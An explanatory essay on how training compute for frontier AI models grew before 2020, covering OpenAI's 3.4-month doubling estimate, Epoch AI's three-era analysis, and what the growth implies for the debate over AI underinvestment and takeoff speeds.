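# Growth in frontier AI training compute before 2020 as evidence about underinvestment

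## What is training compute, and why would its growth bear on underinvestment?

Between 2012 and 2018, the amount of computation used in the largest AI training runs doubled every few months, far faster than computer hardware was improving. People who study AI progress disagree about what this shows. Some take it as evidence that companies were not underinvesting in AI before 2020, since they were increasing their spending about as fast as anyone sensibly could. Others reply that spending started at almost nothing and was still small at the end of the period. The disagreement matters mostly because underinvestment in a technology makes it possible for someone with a large budget to make sudden progress.

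### What a training run is and what the count covers

Most of these systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, a computer feeds the network an example, such as a photograph, and calculates the network's answer (the forward pass). It then works backward through the network to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. The run repeats this for millions of examples, often going through the whole collection many times. Using the finished model is called inference.

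Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a model's final training run. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, describes a FLOP as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in something like scientific notation. FLOP/s instead measures a machine's speed, in floating-point operations per second.

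A worked case from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the analysis that made the fast growth widely known, gives a feel for the count. ResNet was an image-recognition network that Microsoft published in 2015. One forward pass on one image took 11.4 billion multiply-and-add steps, and each step is two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass because, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, every layer needs two further calculations of roughly the same size. One full cycle therefore costs three forward passes. The run went through 1.2 million images 128 times:

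11.4 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 128 ≈ 1.05 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Because numbers like this are unwieldy, OpenAI used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day (86,400 seconds) completes about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. OpenAI compared the unit to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time. Training ResNet took about 0.12 petaflop/s-days.

Training compute varies enormously between models. In Epoch AI's database, AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that drew many researchers to neural networks, took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, or about 0.005 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in May 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 660,000 times as much. The estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

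The count covers only the final training run. It excludes earlier experiments and abandoned versions, salaries, the cost of gathering data, and inference, which according to OpenAI used most of the world's neural-network computing in 2018. Total computing capacity is also a separate quantity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI chips, weighted by performance, tripled in 2025, but one could not calculate the size of the largest training run from that figure.

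OpenAI measured compute because, of the three things AI progress depends on (algorithms, data and compute), only compute is easy to count. It also thought compute per model was the measure most likely to track how powerful the best models are. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* pointed out that the data describe only the best-resourced projects. They are therefore much weaker evidence for anyone who thinks progress depends on the compute a typical talented researcher can afford. OpenAI's own list of important results that used little compute gives that view some support. The first Transformer, the network design on which later language models build, took about 0.09 petaflop/s-days to train in 2017, less than ResNet had taken two years earlier.

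### From doubling times to yearly factors

Writers on this subject usually give growth as a doubling time, the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double. To turn a doubling time of *d* months into a yearly factor, count the doublings that fit into twelve months and raise two to that power:

yearly factor = 2^(12/*d*)

With a doubling time of 3.4 months, about 3.5 doublings fit into a year, and 2^3.53 is about 11.5.

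| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5× | about 205,000× | 11 months |
| 5.7 months | 4.3× | about 1,500× | 19 months |
| 9.9 months | 2.3× | about 67× | 33 months |
| 24 months | 1.4× | about 5.7× | 80 months |

The 3.4-month doubling time is OpenAI's estimate, which it also gave more loosely as tenfold growth each year. The figures of 5.7 and 9.9 months are later estimates by Epoch AI for differently chosen sets of models. Two years is how long the number of transistors on a chip takes to double under Moore's law. Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months produces about 140 times as much growth as doubling every 5.7 months, so the estimate of total growth depends heavily on which doubling time is used.

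Growth this fast hardly fits on an ordinary chart. Suppose the bar for the latest year is one meter tall and compute grows 11.5-fold a year. The bar for the year before is then about nine centimeters tall, the one before that less than a centimeter, and everything earlier is invisible. Analysts therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, usually ten. OpenAI's chart ran from one ten-thousandth of a petaflop/s-day to ten thousand. If compute starts at *C*₀ and multiplies by *g* each year, then after *t* years

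log *C* = log *C*₀ + *t* × log *g*

which is the equation of a straight line. The slope depends only on the growth factor and the starting height only on the starting amount. Such a chart is very good for comparing rates of growth. It is poor at conveying whether the amounts are large or small, because it has no zero, and a line that begins at ten dollars climbs just as steeply as one that begins at ten million.

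The compute used in a training run equals the money spent on computing multiplied by the number of operations each dollar buys, so compute can grow without more spending if hardware gets cheaper. But cheaper hardware alone could not account for this growth. If a dollar bought 1.4 times as many operations each year, an 11.5-fold annual rise in compute would still require spending to rise roughly eightfold a year. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them, and Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending. A record of arithmetic operations can therefore serve as evidence about investment.

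### Why it matters whether AI was underinvested

The question comes up most often in a long-running argument about how abruptly very powerful AI would arrive. If people spent far less on AI before 2020 than its prospects justified, large gains were left unrealized, and a sudden increase in spending could have produced them abruptly. If investors were already scaling up as fast as was sensible, they had presumably made the easy gains along the way, and progress should be smoother. Participants use the word "overhang" for computing power that somebody could already afford and use to build much stronger systems, but that nobody is using for that purpose.

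Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the clearest statement of the link in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He argued that if someone can raise a given sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half that sum to train one that could transform the world but not take it over, because the earlier investors would have had six months of extraordinary profits. Somebody should therefore have taken each intermediate step before the next one became possible.

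The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a far more abrupt course, went through that essay in September 2021 and then debated it with Christiano online. In the transcript, Christiano says that improvement comes more easily where people have not yet spent much money, and predicts that they will spend heavily on all the relevant technologies before AI becomes very powerful. His expectation of smooth progress thus depends on early investment. He says he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if research spending leapt from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky doubts that investment grows in such an orderly way, because a slightly weaker system may exist but its results may not persuade a company's board to commit $100 million.

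*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates how neglect produces a jump with the example of a company that improves its products for years but has no sales department. When the chief executive finally sets one up, sales go from nearly nothing to millions of units overnight. From outside this looks like a sudden gain in ability, but it can happen only where someone has long overlooked an obvious way to make money. The post uses the example to explain how evolution could have left the mental capacities of apes undeveloped, and it contrasts evolution with AI companies, which have every reason to look for such improvements. The growth of training compute before 2020 is evidence about whether those companies were looking hard enough. The answer has practical importance because gradual progress would give governments and researchers weaker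 systems to learn from before the dangerous ones arrive.

People who think AI was not neglected can point to the growth in training compute. The largest runs were growing about tenfold a year, which would be unlikely if investors were ignoring the field. According to OpenAI, engineering set much of the pace. Between 2014 and 2016, spreading a run over more chips brought diminishing returns, which limited the value of bigger runs. Runs grew again once new methods and faster connections between chips had eased that limit. Extra money would have achieved little in the meantime. Investors who are unsure of their returns also have good reason to increase spending in steps. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors in the 2020s, when the sums are much larger, could in theory scale up by several orders of magnitude at once, but that uncertainty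 pushes them to invest and see what the product earns before deciding whether to invest more.

The opposing argument is that spending on training compute started so low that it could grow quickly and still be too small. AlexNet was trained in less than a week on two gaming graphics cards. By 2018, OpenAI believed that the hardware used for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. It put the world's yearly hardware budget at $1 trillion, more than 100,000 times as much, and noted that companies could afford far more chips for training or could divert them from inference. Almost any activity that starts with a few thousand dollars will grow by a large percentage once someone invests in it seriously, and rapid growth is to be expected when investors begin to correct a long period of underinvestment.

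### What underinvestment means

Economists define the right amount of investment by what the next dollar would return. Macmillan's *Spillovers Mean There Is Too Little Investment in R&D*, a textbook figure, places the best level of research spending where the benefit of a little more just equals its cost. Underinvestment is spending below that level, where another dollar would return more than a dollar. A company can spend the right amount for its shareholders but too little for society, because society also gains when other firms learn from the company's research.

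Economists can measure underinvestment as the ratio of the money people should have spent to the money they did spend. Jones and Williams (1998), in *Measuring The Social Return To R&D*, estimated that the best level of research and development spending, counting the benefits to society, was at least two to four times the actual level.

The warranted level of AI investment before 2020 is the spending that expected returns would have justified, given what people knew at the time. This is a more useful standard than one set with hindsight, since an investment that paid off can still have been a bad decision. Hindsight would also be unfair, because nobody in 2013 knew how well large networks would work. The warranted level is hard to observe because it depends on expectations that few investors wrote down. Wachter infers expectations about AI from the investment actually under way, by assuming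 that the last dollar invested just breaks even and calculating how large a gain in productivity would justify the spending. The result is an increase by a factor of about 2.7. This method cannot detect underinvestment, because it assumes that investors are spending what their expectations warrant.

All of these definitions concern the level of spending, and the growth rate alone doesn't determine whether that level is too low. For example, a technology might warrant a steady $10 million a year, while actual spending starts at $10,000 and multiplies by ten every year. Although the growth rate is constant, spending is a thousand times too low in the first year, exactly right in the fourth, and ten times too high in the fifth.

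## How did OpenAI arrive at a doubling every 3.4 months?

OpenAI got the figure by fitting a straight line to the estimated training compute of fifteen AI systems, plotted on a logarithmic scale. It published the chart on May 16, 2018, in a post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They chose systems that were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. Seven of the systems, including AlexNet and ResNet, mainly recognized images. Four played games, two translated text, one transcribed speech, and one designed neural networks automatically.

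According to the footnotes, OpenAI's count of operations ignored ensembles, in which researchers train several networks and combine their answers. OpenAI also counted each addition or multiplication as one operation regardless of its numerical precision, so low-precision operations counted as much as high-precision ones, even though they are easier for hardware to perform.

### Two estimates for AlexNet

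Where a paper described its network fully, OpenAI counted the operations, as in the ResNet example above. AlexNet needed about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps for each image, and its training run went through 1.2 million images 90 times:

1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 × 0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI reports 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. The small difference is presumably rounding in the inputs.

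Where a paper left out the details, OpenAI worked from the hardware. AlexNet's creators wrote that training took five to six days on two GTX 580s. These are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for drawing video games that are also good at doing many simple calculations at once. Each could in principle perform 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second. Real programs run well below that speed, and OpenAI assumed from its own experience that a GPU achieves 33% of it:

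2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 5.5 × 86,400 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI gives this as 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, 7% above the other estimate. It used both methods wherever it could, and they agreed fairly well elsewhere too:

| System | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | GPU time (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 |
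| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 |

OpenAI aimed to be accurate only to within a factor of two or three, and confirmed most of its estimates with the systems' creators. Its estimate for Google's Neural Machine Translation, one of the larger ones, is much more of a guess. The published hardware and running time imply about 2.4 petaflop/s-days. But the version that Google put into service was trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data, in one pass instead of ten, so it should have needed 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI multiplied by the geometric mean of 10 and 100, about 32, and arrived at 79 petaflop/s-days. The true number could be from about 24 to 240.

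### Eighteen doublings

AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is at the other end of the chart. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, puts its training compute at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. That is about 344,000 times AlexNet's 0.0054, which OpenAI reported as an increase of more than 300,000 times. An increase of 344,000 times is about 18.4 doublings. DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, 61 months after AlexNet in September 2012, so the endpoints alone give a doubling time of 3.3 months, close to the 3.4 months from the fitted line.

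The post originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and said that Moore's law, with an 18-month doubling, would have yielded only a 12-fold increase over the period. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), which appeared the day after the post, quotes these figures. The chart's caption gave the best-fit doubling time as 3.43 months. OpenAI later changed the headline figure to 3.4 months, the Moore's law doubling time to two years, and the 12-fold increase to sevenfold. It made these changes without new measurements of AI systems, and older articles still repeat the 3.5-month figure.

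The change to Moore's law matters more for the investment question. With an 18-month doubling, spending would have had to grow about 7.2-fold a year to produce the rise in compute, instead of the roughly eightfold calculated earlier, because faster hardware progress would have accounted for more of the growth.

### More chips, running for longer

OpenAI divided the history into four phases by the hardware in use. Before 2012, few machine-learning researchers used GPUs, and any of the results on the chart would have been difficult to achieve. From 2012 to 2014, most projects used one to eight GPUs, each rated at 1 to 2 trillion operations a second, because few groups had the infrastructure to train on more. Their runs used 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days. From 2014 to 2016, the large projects used 10 to 100 GPUs, each rated at 5 to 10 trillion operations a second, and reached 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days.

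In 2016 and 2017, researchers found several ways to use far more chips at once. Some researchers trained networks on huge batches of examples. Others used architecture search, in which a program tries out thousands of network designs, or expert iteration, in which a program searches ahead for good moves and then trains its network to imitate what the search found. Both are easy to split across many machines, since one machine can test a design or play a game without waiting for the others. Faster connections between chips also helped, as did tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designed specifically for neural networks.

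OpenAI's worksheets support its view that the growth came mainly from using more chips and paying for them. The worksheets list the hardware behind several of the estimates, which makes it possible to split the growth into parts:

| System | Chips | Rated speed of each chip (trillion operations a second) | Days | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2 | 1.58 | 5.5 | 0.0058 |
| Xception (images) | 60 | 8.5 | 30 | 5.0 |
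| Neural Architecture Search | 800 | 4.2 | 28 | 31 |

Xception took about 880 times as much compute as AlexNet. It used 30 times as many chips, each 5.4 times as fast, for 5.5 times as long. Neural Architecture Search took about 5,400 times as much compute as AlexNet, and faster chips account for a factor of only 2.7. The rest came from using 400 times as many chips for five times as long, and someone had to buy or rent those chips. Chip prices differ, so the number of chips is only a rough measure of spending, but hardware progress seems unlikely to explain most of these increases.

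The architecture search also fits poorly into a measure of compute per model. By OpenAI's count, it trained 12,800 separate networks, each using about 0.0017 petaflop/s-days, less than a third of what AlexNet used. Counting them all is defensible because the program that proposes the designs learns from every trial. But if a human team had tried 12,800 designs and kept the best, the chart would have included only the compute used to train that one.

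### What limited the number of chips

Until about 2016, diminishing returns from data parallelism limited larger training runs. Data parallelism splits a batch of training examples among many chips, then combines the adjustments each chip calculates. More chips allow bigger batches, but beyond some size the network learns hardly anything extra from a bigger batch.

OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), which came out seven months after the compute post, offers a way to predict where that happens. The adjustment that training calls for at each step is known as the gradient. A batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient that the whole data set would give. The noise scale compares the typical squared error of an estimate from a single example with the squared size of the true gradient:

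noise scale = (average squared error from one example) / (squared size of the true gradient)

With a batch of *B* examples, the relative squared error is the noise scale divided by *B*. Suppose the noise scale is 1,000. With batches of 10, the squared error is 100 times the signal, so doubling the batch lets the run finish in about half the time for the same total compute. With batches of 10,000, the squared error is only a tenth of the signal, so doubling the batch doubles the work in each step and saves almost no steps.

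OpenAI tested this on image recognition, language modeling and games by training at many batch sizes, and the speedups matched the predictions fairly closely. The useful batch size differed by a factor of more than 10,000 between the simple video game Pong and the five-player version of Dota 2, a complex strategy game. It also tended to grow tenfold or more during a training run, as the network went from learning obvious patterns to learning subtle ones.

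Better methods could also raise the ceiling. Google Research's *Measuring the Limits of Data Parallel Training for Neural Networks* reports that a transformer could use much larger batches than an LSTM, an older type of language network, on the same text. Training on 1,000 times as much text did not allow larger batches, but small changes to the training algorithm could allow much larger ones. Spending more on chips alone would therefore have run into limits that depended on the task and on how much researchers had learned. The rise in compute partly reflects that learning, as well as what companies would pay.

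In *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hernandez said that earlier learning systems had never performed well enough to make anyone want to keep increasing investment, but that AlexNet beat hand-built image-recognition systems by a wide margin and made commercial uses easy to imagine. Compute could then grow faster than the number of researchers, because training a researcher takes years, while many chips were already in data centers and gaming machines doing other work.

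Hernandez also thought that training models cost little compared with running them. By this account, Google calculated in 2013 or 2014 that it would have to double its data centers if about a fifth of searches came in by voice. A company facing that expense can justify spending a lot on training. This suggests that some of the early spending was based on fairly ordinary business calculations, although we can't tell from one remembered example how common they were.

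### The years before 2012

In 2019 OpenAI extended the chart back to the perceptron, a simple learning machine of the 1950s, by adding about ten older systems. From 1959 to 2012, training compute doubled roughly every two years, about as fast as Moore's law. At that rate, it would double 26 or 27 times in 53 years, growing by a factor of about 100 million. With a doubling every 3.4 months, the same growth would take seven and a half years. The older estimates are rougher, and OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

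OpenAI noticed that the "AI winters", periods when funding and enthusiasm collapsed, hardly appear in this record, but this doesn't show that the winters did little harm to investment. The chart has no systems between the perceptron and NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, so it could not have shown a slump in the 1970s. It also leaves out expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, which according to OpenAI attracted substantial investment, because they required no training run and so have no training compute.

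For a fuller history, OpenAI refers readers to *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998). Moravec reports that from 1960 to 1990, computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed near one million instructions a second. This casts doubt on the steady growth in OpenAI's trend line over those decades, but doesn't flatly contradict it, because a training run can also grow by lasting longer.

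Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, also gives the prices. In the mid-1960s AI researchers had access to $10 million supercomputers. In the 1970s they had $1 million machines, by the early 1980s $100,000 minicomputers, and by the late 1980s $10,000 workstations. The price of the machine fell a thousandfold and its speed hardly changed. (There were many more machines by the end, so total spending fell by less.)

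Falling hardware prices are a serious problem for using compute to measure investment. When hardware is getting cheaper, constant spending produces steady growth in compute, and a deep cut in spending can look like a pause in growth. We would expect compute to double roughly every two years even if nobody raised the budget for a training run. Compute is a much better guide to investment from 2012 to 2018, when it grew far faster than hardware improved.

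### How well the 3.4 months holds up

Errors in the individual estimates have little effect on the doubling time, because a mistake of one or two doublings is small compared with the total. Suppose OpenAI's figure for AlexNet was three times too low and its figure for AlphaGo Zero three times too high. The true increase would then be about 38,000-fold, or 15.2 doublings in 61 months, giving a doubling time of 4.0 months. If both errors were in the opposite direction, the doubling time would be 2.8 months.

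The choice of systems matters more. With only fifteen points, one can ask what the trend would have looked like if it had ended earlier. Starting from AlexNet each time and using OpenAI's estimates:

| Last system | Published | Petaflop/s-days | Doubling time since AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speech 2 | December 2015 | 0.30 | 6.7 months |
| Neural Machine Translation | September 2016 | 79 | 3.5 months |
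| Xception | October 2016 | 5.0 | 5.0 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1,860 | 3.3 months |

The table gives nearly the same doubling time if the series stops at Google's translation system and leaves out AlphaGo Zero, so that one program did not produce the whole result. The wide uncertainty about the translation system moves the answer only between 3.1 and 4.0 months. But the fast pace does depend on 2016 and 2017. At the end of 2015, the chart would have shown a doubling time of around seven months. Between Deep Speech 2 and AlphaGo Zero, the largest run on the chart grew about 6,200-fold in 22 months, which is more than two thirds of all the doublings since AlexNet. A steady 3.4 months therefore describes the period poorly, because growth was fast for three years and then much faster for two.

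Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, found a doubling time of 3.7 months for the same years using 31 systems, so OpenAI's average at least holds up in a larger sample. They also caution against fitting trends to record-setting runs, because outliers tend to dominate the result. Not all of OpenAI's fifteen systems set records, but OpenAI deliberately looked for systems that used a lot of compute and left the low-compute results mentioned earlier off its chart. Those include generative adversarial networks, a 2014 method for producing realistic images, which used less than 0.006 petaflop/s-days.

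The rule was not always applied consistently either. DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games in 2013, took 0.000027 petaflop/s-days to train, about half a percent of what AlexNet had used the year before. That doesn't seem like a lot of compute for its time. Such a low point near the beginning of the chart makes the fitted line steeper.

Following the largest runs is a reasonable way to judge investment, since they show how much compute the most willing backers would fund. But the chart may understate the size of the largest runs, because a company could choose not to disclose one. In 2018 OpenAI thought companies might already be running applications on AlphaGo Zero's scale in their products.

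## What are Epoch's three eras, and how firm is the large-scale era?

Sevilla and colleagues divide the history of training compute into a slow era before 2010, a much faster one after it, and a "large-scale era" from late 2015, when a few companies began training models with far more compute than the general trend. The evidence for the change around 2010 is strong. The large-scale era is much less certain, but it bears more directly on investment, because a jump above the trend suggests that companies abruptly decided to spend much more.

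### How the authors measured the trends

The paper covers 123 "milestone" systems published between 1952 and 2022, about eight times as many as OpenAI used in 2018. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also needed some sign of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations, historical interest or use in a notable product. The authors used their own judgment for papers from 2020 onward, which had little time to collect citations.

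None of these rules concerns compute, so unlike OpenAI's list, this collection covers well-known research in general, including work that used little compute. But Epoch dropped a few systems with unusually little compute, often from new areas such as poker and hide-and-seek.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated compute with OpenAI's two methods, but had to guess more often. When a paper didn't name its hardware, they often inferred the GPU from the year of publication, and they often assumed that it ran at 10% of its rated speed, whereas OpenAI had assumed 33%. If the assumption was wrong by the same factor throughout, it raised or lowered the whole trend line without changing its slope, so the error matters less for doubling times than for comparing one system with another.

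For each trend, the authors fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as OpenAI had done, and measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They drew a new sample of systems at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two, and fitted the line again. They repeated this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

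| Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19, all scales | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022 | 72 regular-scale | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022 | 16 large-scale | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

There is a wide gap between the first and second intervals, so the acceleration around 2010 is hard to doubt. The second and third intervals overlap, and Epoch accepts that the apparently slower growth of large-scale models may be noise.

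The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the database that grew out of this paper, now allows for errors of a factor of 3 for the best-documented entries, 10 for the next grade and about 31 for the most speculative. Errors of that size would mostly average out over 72 systems, but could shift a trend based on 16.

### Why the deep learning era starts in 2010

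Most histories start the deep learning era with AlexNet in 2012, but Sevilla and colleagues point out that some earlier systems were already as large, ran on GPUs or clearly beat older methods. Researchers had described using GPUs for machine learning by 2005 and had trained image-recognition networks on them by 2006. In 2009, one group used them to train a 100-million-parameter network. By 2010 there were networks about as deep as AlexNet, and neural networks had clearly beaten earlier results on handwritten digits and on a standard language task. Speech researchers also came to see deep learning as the way forward between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet won its competition.

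The choice of starting date hardly affects the growth rate. In the paper's comparison, the training compute of regular-scale models doubles every 5.6 months if the deep learning era begins in 2010 and every 5.7 months if it begins in 2012.

The earlier date is more relevant to the question of underinvestment. The main ingredients of AlexNet existed several years before any company paid for a large training run, and training it took only two gaming graphics cards. Somebody could have tried the same thing a few years earlier for very little money. This is some evidence of underinvestment before 2012, although it is easier in hindsight to see which of the many ideas deserved funding.

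### How the authors picked the large-scale models

The large-scale era begins with AlphaGo, the first of DeepMind's Go programs. The authors looked at their chart, marked by eye the models that seemed to belong to a separate, higher group, and then searched for a rule that would reproduce their choice. The rule compares each model with the systems published within two years of it:

*z* = (log compute of the model − average log compute of its neighbors) / (standard deviation of the neighbors' log compute)

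From 2016 on, a model counts as large-scale if its *z* is at least 0.76. Suppose its neighbors average 10¹⁹ FLOP on the logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. The cutoff is then 0.76 × 1.5 = 1.14 orders of magnitude above the average, or about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

If the logarithms of compute followed a bell curve around one trend, about 22% of systems would pass a cutoff of 0.76 standard deviations. In the paper's data for 2016 to 2022, 20 of 83 systems (24%) pass. A single trend with ordinary scatter would thus have produced nearly as many "large-scale" models.

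The authors tested the rule by moving the cutoff:

| Cutoff | Large-scale systems | Their doubling time | Doubling time of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months | 6.7 months |

They conclude that the differences are small, which is true of the growth rates. But the test doesn't show that there are two groups. If there were, we would expect few systems between them, yet twelve fall between the cutoffs of 0.54 and 0.76, about twice as many as we would expect from a bell curve. The authors also list thirteen models that could reasonably go in either group, including OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, and the image generator DALL-E.

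"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" is also inconsistent about how far the large-scale models stood above the trend. The abstract puts the gap at 10 to 100 times, while the conclusion puts it at 100 to 1,000 times when the new trend started. These could both be right, because the gap between the fitted lines narrows over time. At the start of 2016, the large-scale line is at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP and the regular one at 3 × 10¹⁸, a gap of about 1,300 times. By early 2022, they are at 6 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²², a gap of 30 times.

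Regular-scale compute doubled every 5.7 months, so a model 100 times above the trend is about three years ahead of it, and a model 1,000 times above is nearly five years ahead. If the large-scale models are a real group, a handful of companies were running experiments in 2016 that typical well-known projects would not match in compute until around 2020.

### Record-setters and the Go programs

Another test avoids the cutoff by using only models that set a new record for training compute. Their compute doubled every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016 and every 8.5 months from 2016 to 2022, but the intervals are very wide because each period has only seven such models. Epoch also sees a jump around September 2015 in this series, though two outliers have a large effect on it.

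These are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) reports that they were the first models above 10²³ FLOP and took more than ten times as much compute as anything before them. Without them, the doubling time of record-setters after 2016 falls to 7.5 months, almost the same as before. Epoch AI's 2024 update, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, leaves both out of its preferred trend because they make growth look faster before 2017 and slower afterward. It adds that most of their compute went on simulated games, which makes them unlike most of modern machine learning.

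Whether those games are counted greatly changes the total. When AlphaGo Zero played against itself, it searched through possible continuations before each move. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that choosing one move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training the network on that move took about 10¹¹ FLOP, or 540 times less. OpenAI's total for AlphaGo Zero is about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting only the training step would reduce it to about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

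Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10²⁰. Leaving out the self-play would account for most of the drop from the earlier figures. With the new figures, the largest run up to October 2017 is Google's translation system, at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The growth in compute since AlexNet is then 14,000-fold instead of 344,000-fold, and the doubling time from AlexNet to October 2017 rises from 3.3 months to 4.4.

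Erben and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2022 paper, think self-play should count, because the network learns directly from the moves and the games would be much less useful for training a different model. The higher figure also seems right for judging investment, because DeepMind needed both the chips that played the games and the ones that adjusted the network, and someone had to pay for all of them.

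The current database also makes late 2015 look less like a turning point, because AlphaGo no longer stands out from earlier systems. Epoch AI puts the first AlphaGo, from October 2015, at 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, only about a quarter more than the 3.0 × 10²⁰ it lists for SNM-skip, a language model from December 2014. The rise is much clearer in 2016. AlphaGo Lee, the next version, reached 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP in January, and by September the translation system had used 22 times as much compute as SNM-skip. Individual estimates are too uncertain to put much weight on the exact order.

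Sevilla and colleagues call the three eras "one of the more speculative contributions" of their paper, and they write in the conclusion that they are not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale models. In 2024, Epoch AI dropped the 0.76 rule and instead tracked the ten largest models at any time. In its current database, described in *AI Models*, Epoch AI uses "large-scale" for any model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. That threshold is more than 200 times the training compute of the first AlphaGo.

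### Why OpenAI found faster growth

The new paper's 5.7 months looks like a correction of OpenAI's 3.4, but over the same years the two data sets agree. The interval around the 3.7 months that Sevilla and colleagues find for OpenAI's period runs from 2.8 to 6.2, which comfortably includes OpenAI's number. The difference comes from the period covered and from splitting the models into two groups:

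| Period | All models | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months | 4.5 months | 3.0 months (from September 2015) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 months | 4.2 months | 8.7 months |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 months | 5.7 months | 10.7 months (from September 2015) |

In the first column, growth over the whole period is slower than growth in either half because the two fitted lines don't meet. The line for the earlier years ends at about 10²¹ FLOP in December 2017, and the line for the later years starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in the same month, 20 times lower. OpenAI's period ended just after a run of exceptionally large systems, which pulled up the end of its line. This made OpenAI's doubling time a poor guide to the years that followed.

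The authors see two ways to interpret the data. Either there was one trend, with compute doubling about every four months until the end of 2017 and about every five months afterward, or the regular trend continued at much the same pace while a separate group of large models split off in late 2015. They favor the second interpretation for two reasons. The first is that the single trend no longer fits after 2017, as an earlier analysis by Alex Lyzhov had found. That argument depends heavily on AlphaGo Zero, because the higher the estimate of its compute, the more growth seems to stall afterward. The second is that they think "a drastic departure in funding" explains the large-scale models.

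### What a sudden step would mean for investment

The direct evidence for a change in funding is thin. It consists of rough outside estimates of the cost of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar (DeepMind's StarCraft program), and GPT-3. These systems date from 2017 to 2020, so the estimates don't cover the 2015 version of AlphaGo, where the break is supposed to begin. Epoch says that without inside knowledge it cannot tell whether these projects continued an existing trend or belonged to a new category. Large-scale models also had unusual budgets partly by definition, since the rule selects models that used unusual amounts of compute.

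If the step was real, at least one company must have decided to spend far more than was normal on a single system, because computing did not become a hundred times cheaper in a year. The money may have been available all along without anyone using it, or a good reason to spend it may have only just appeared.

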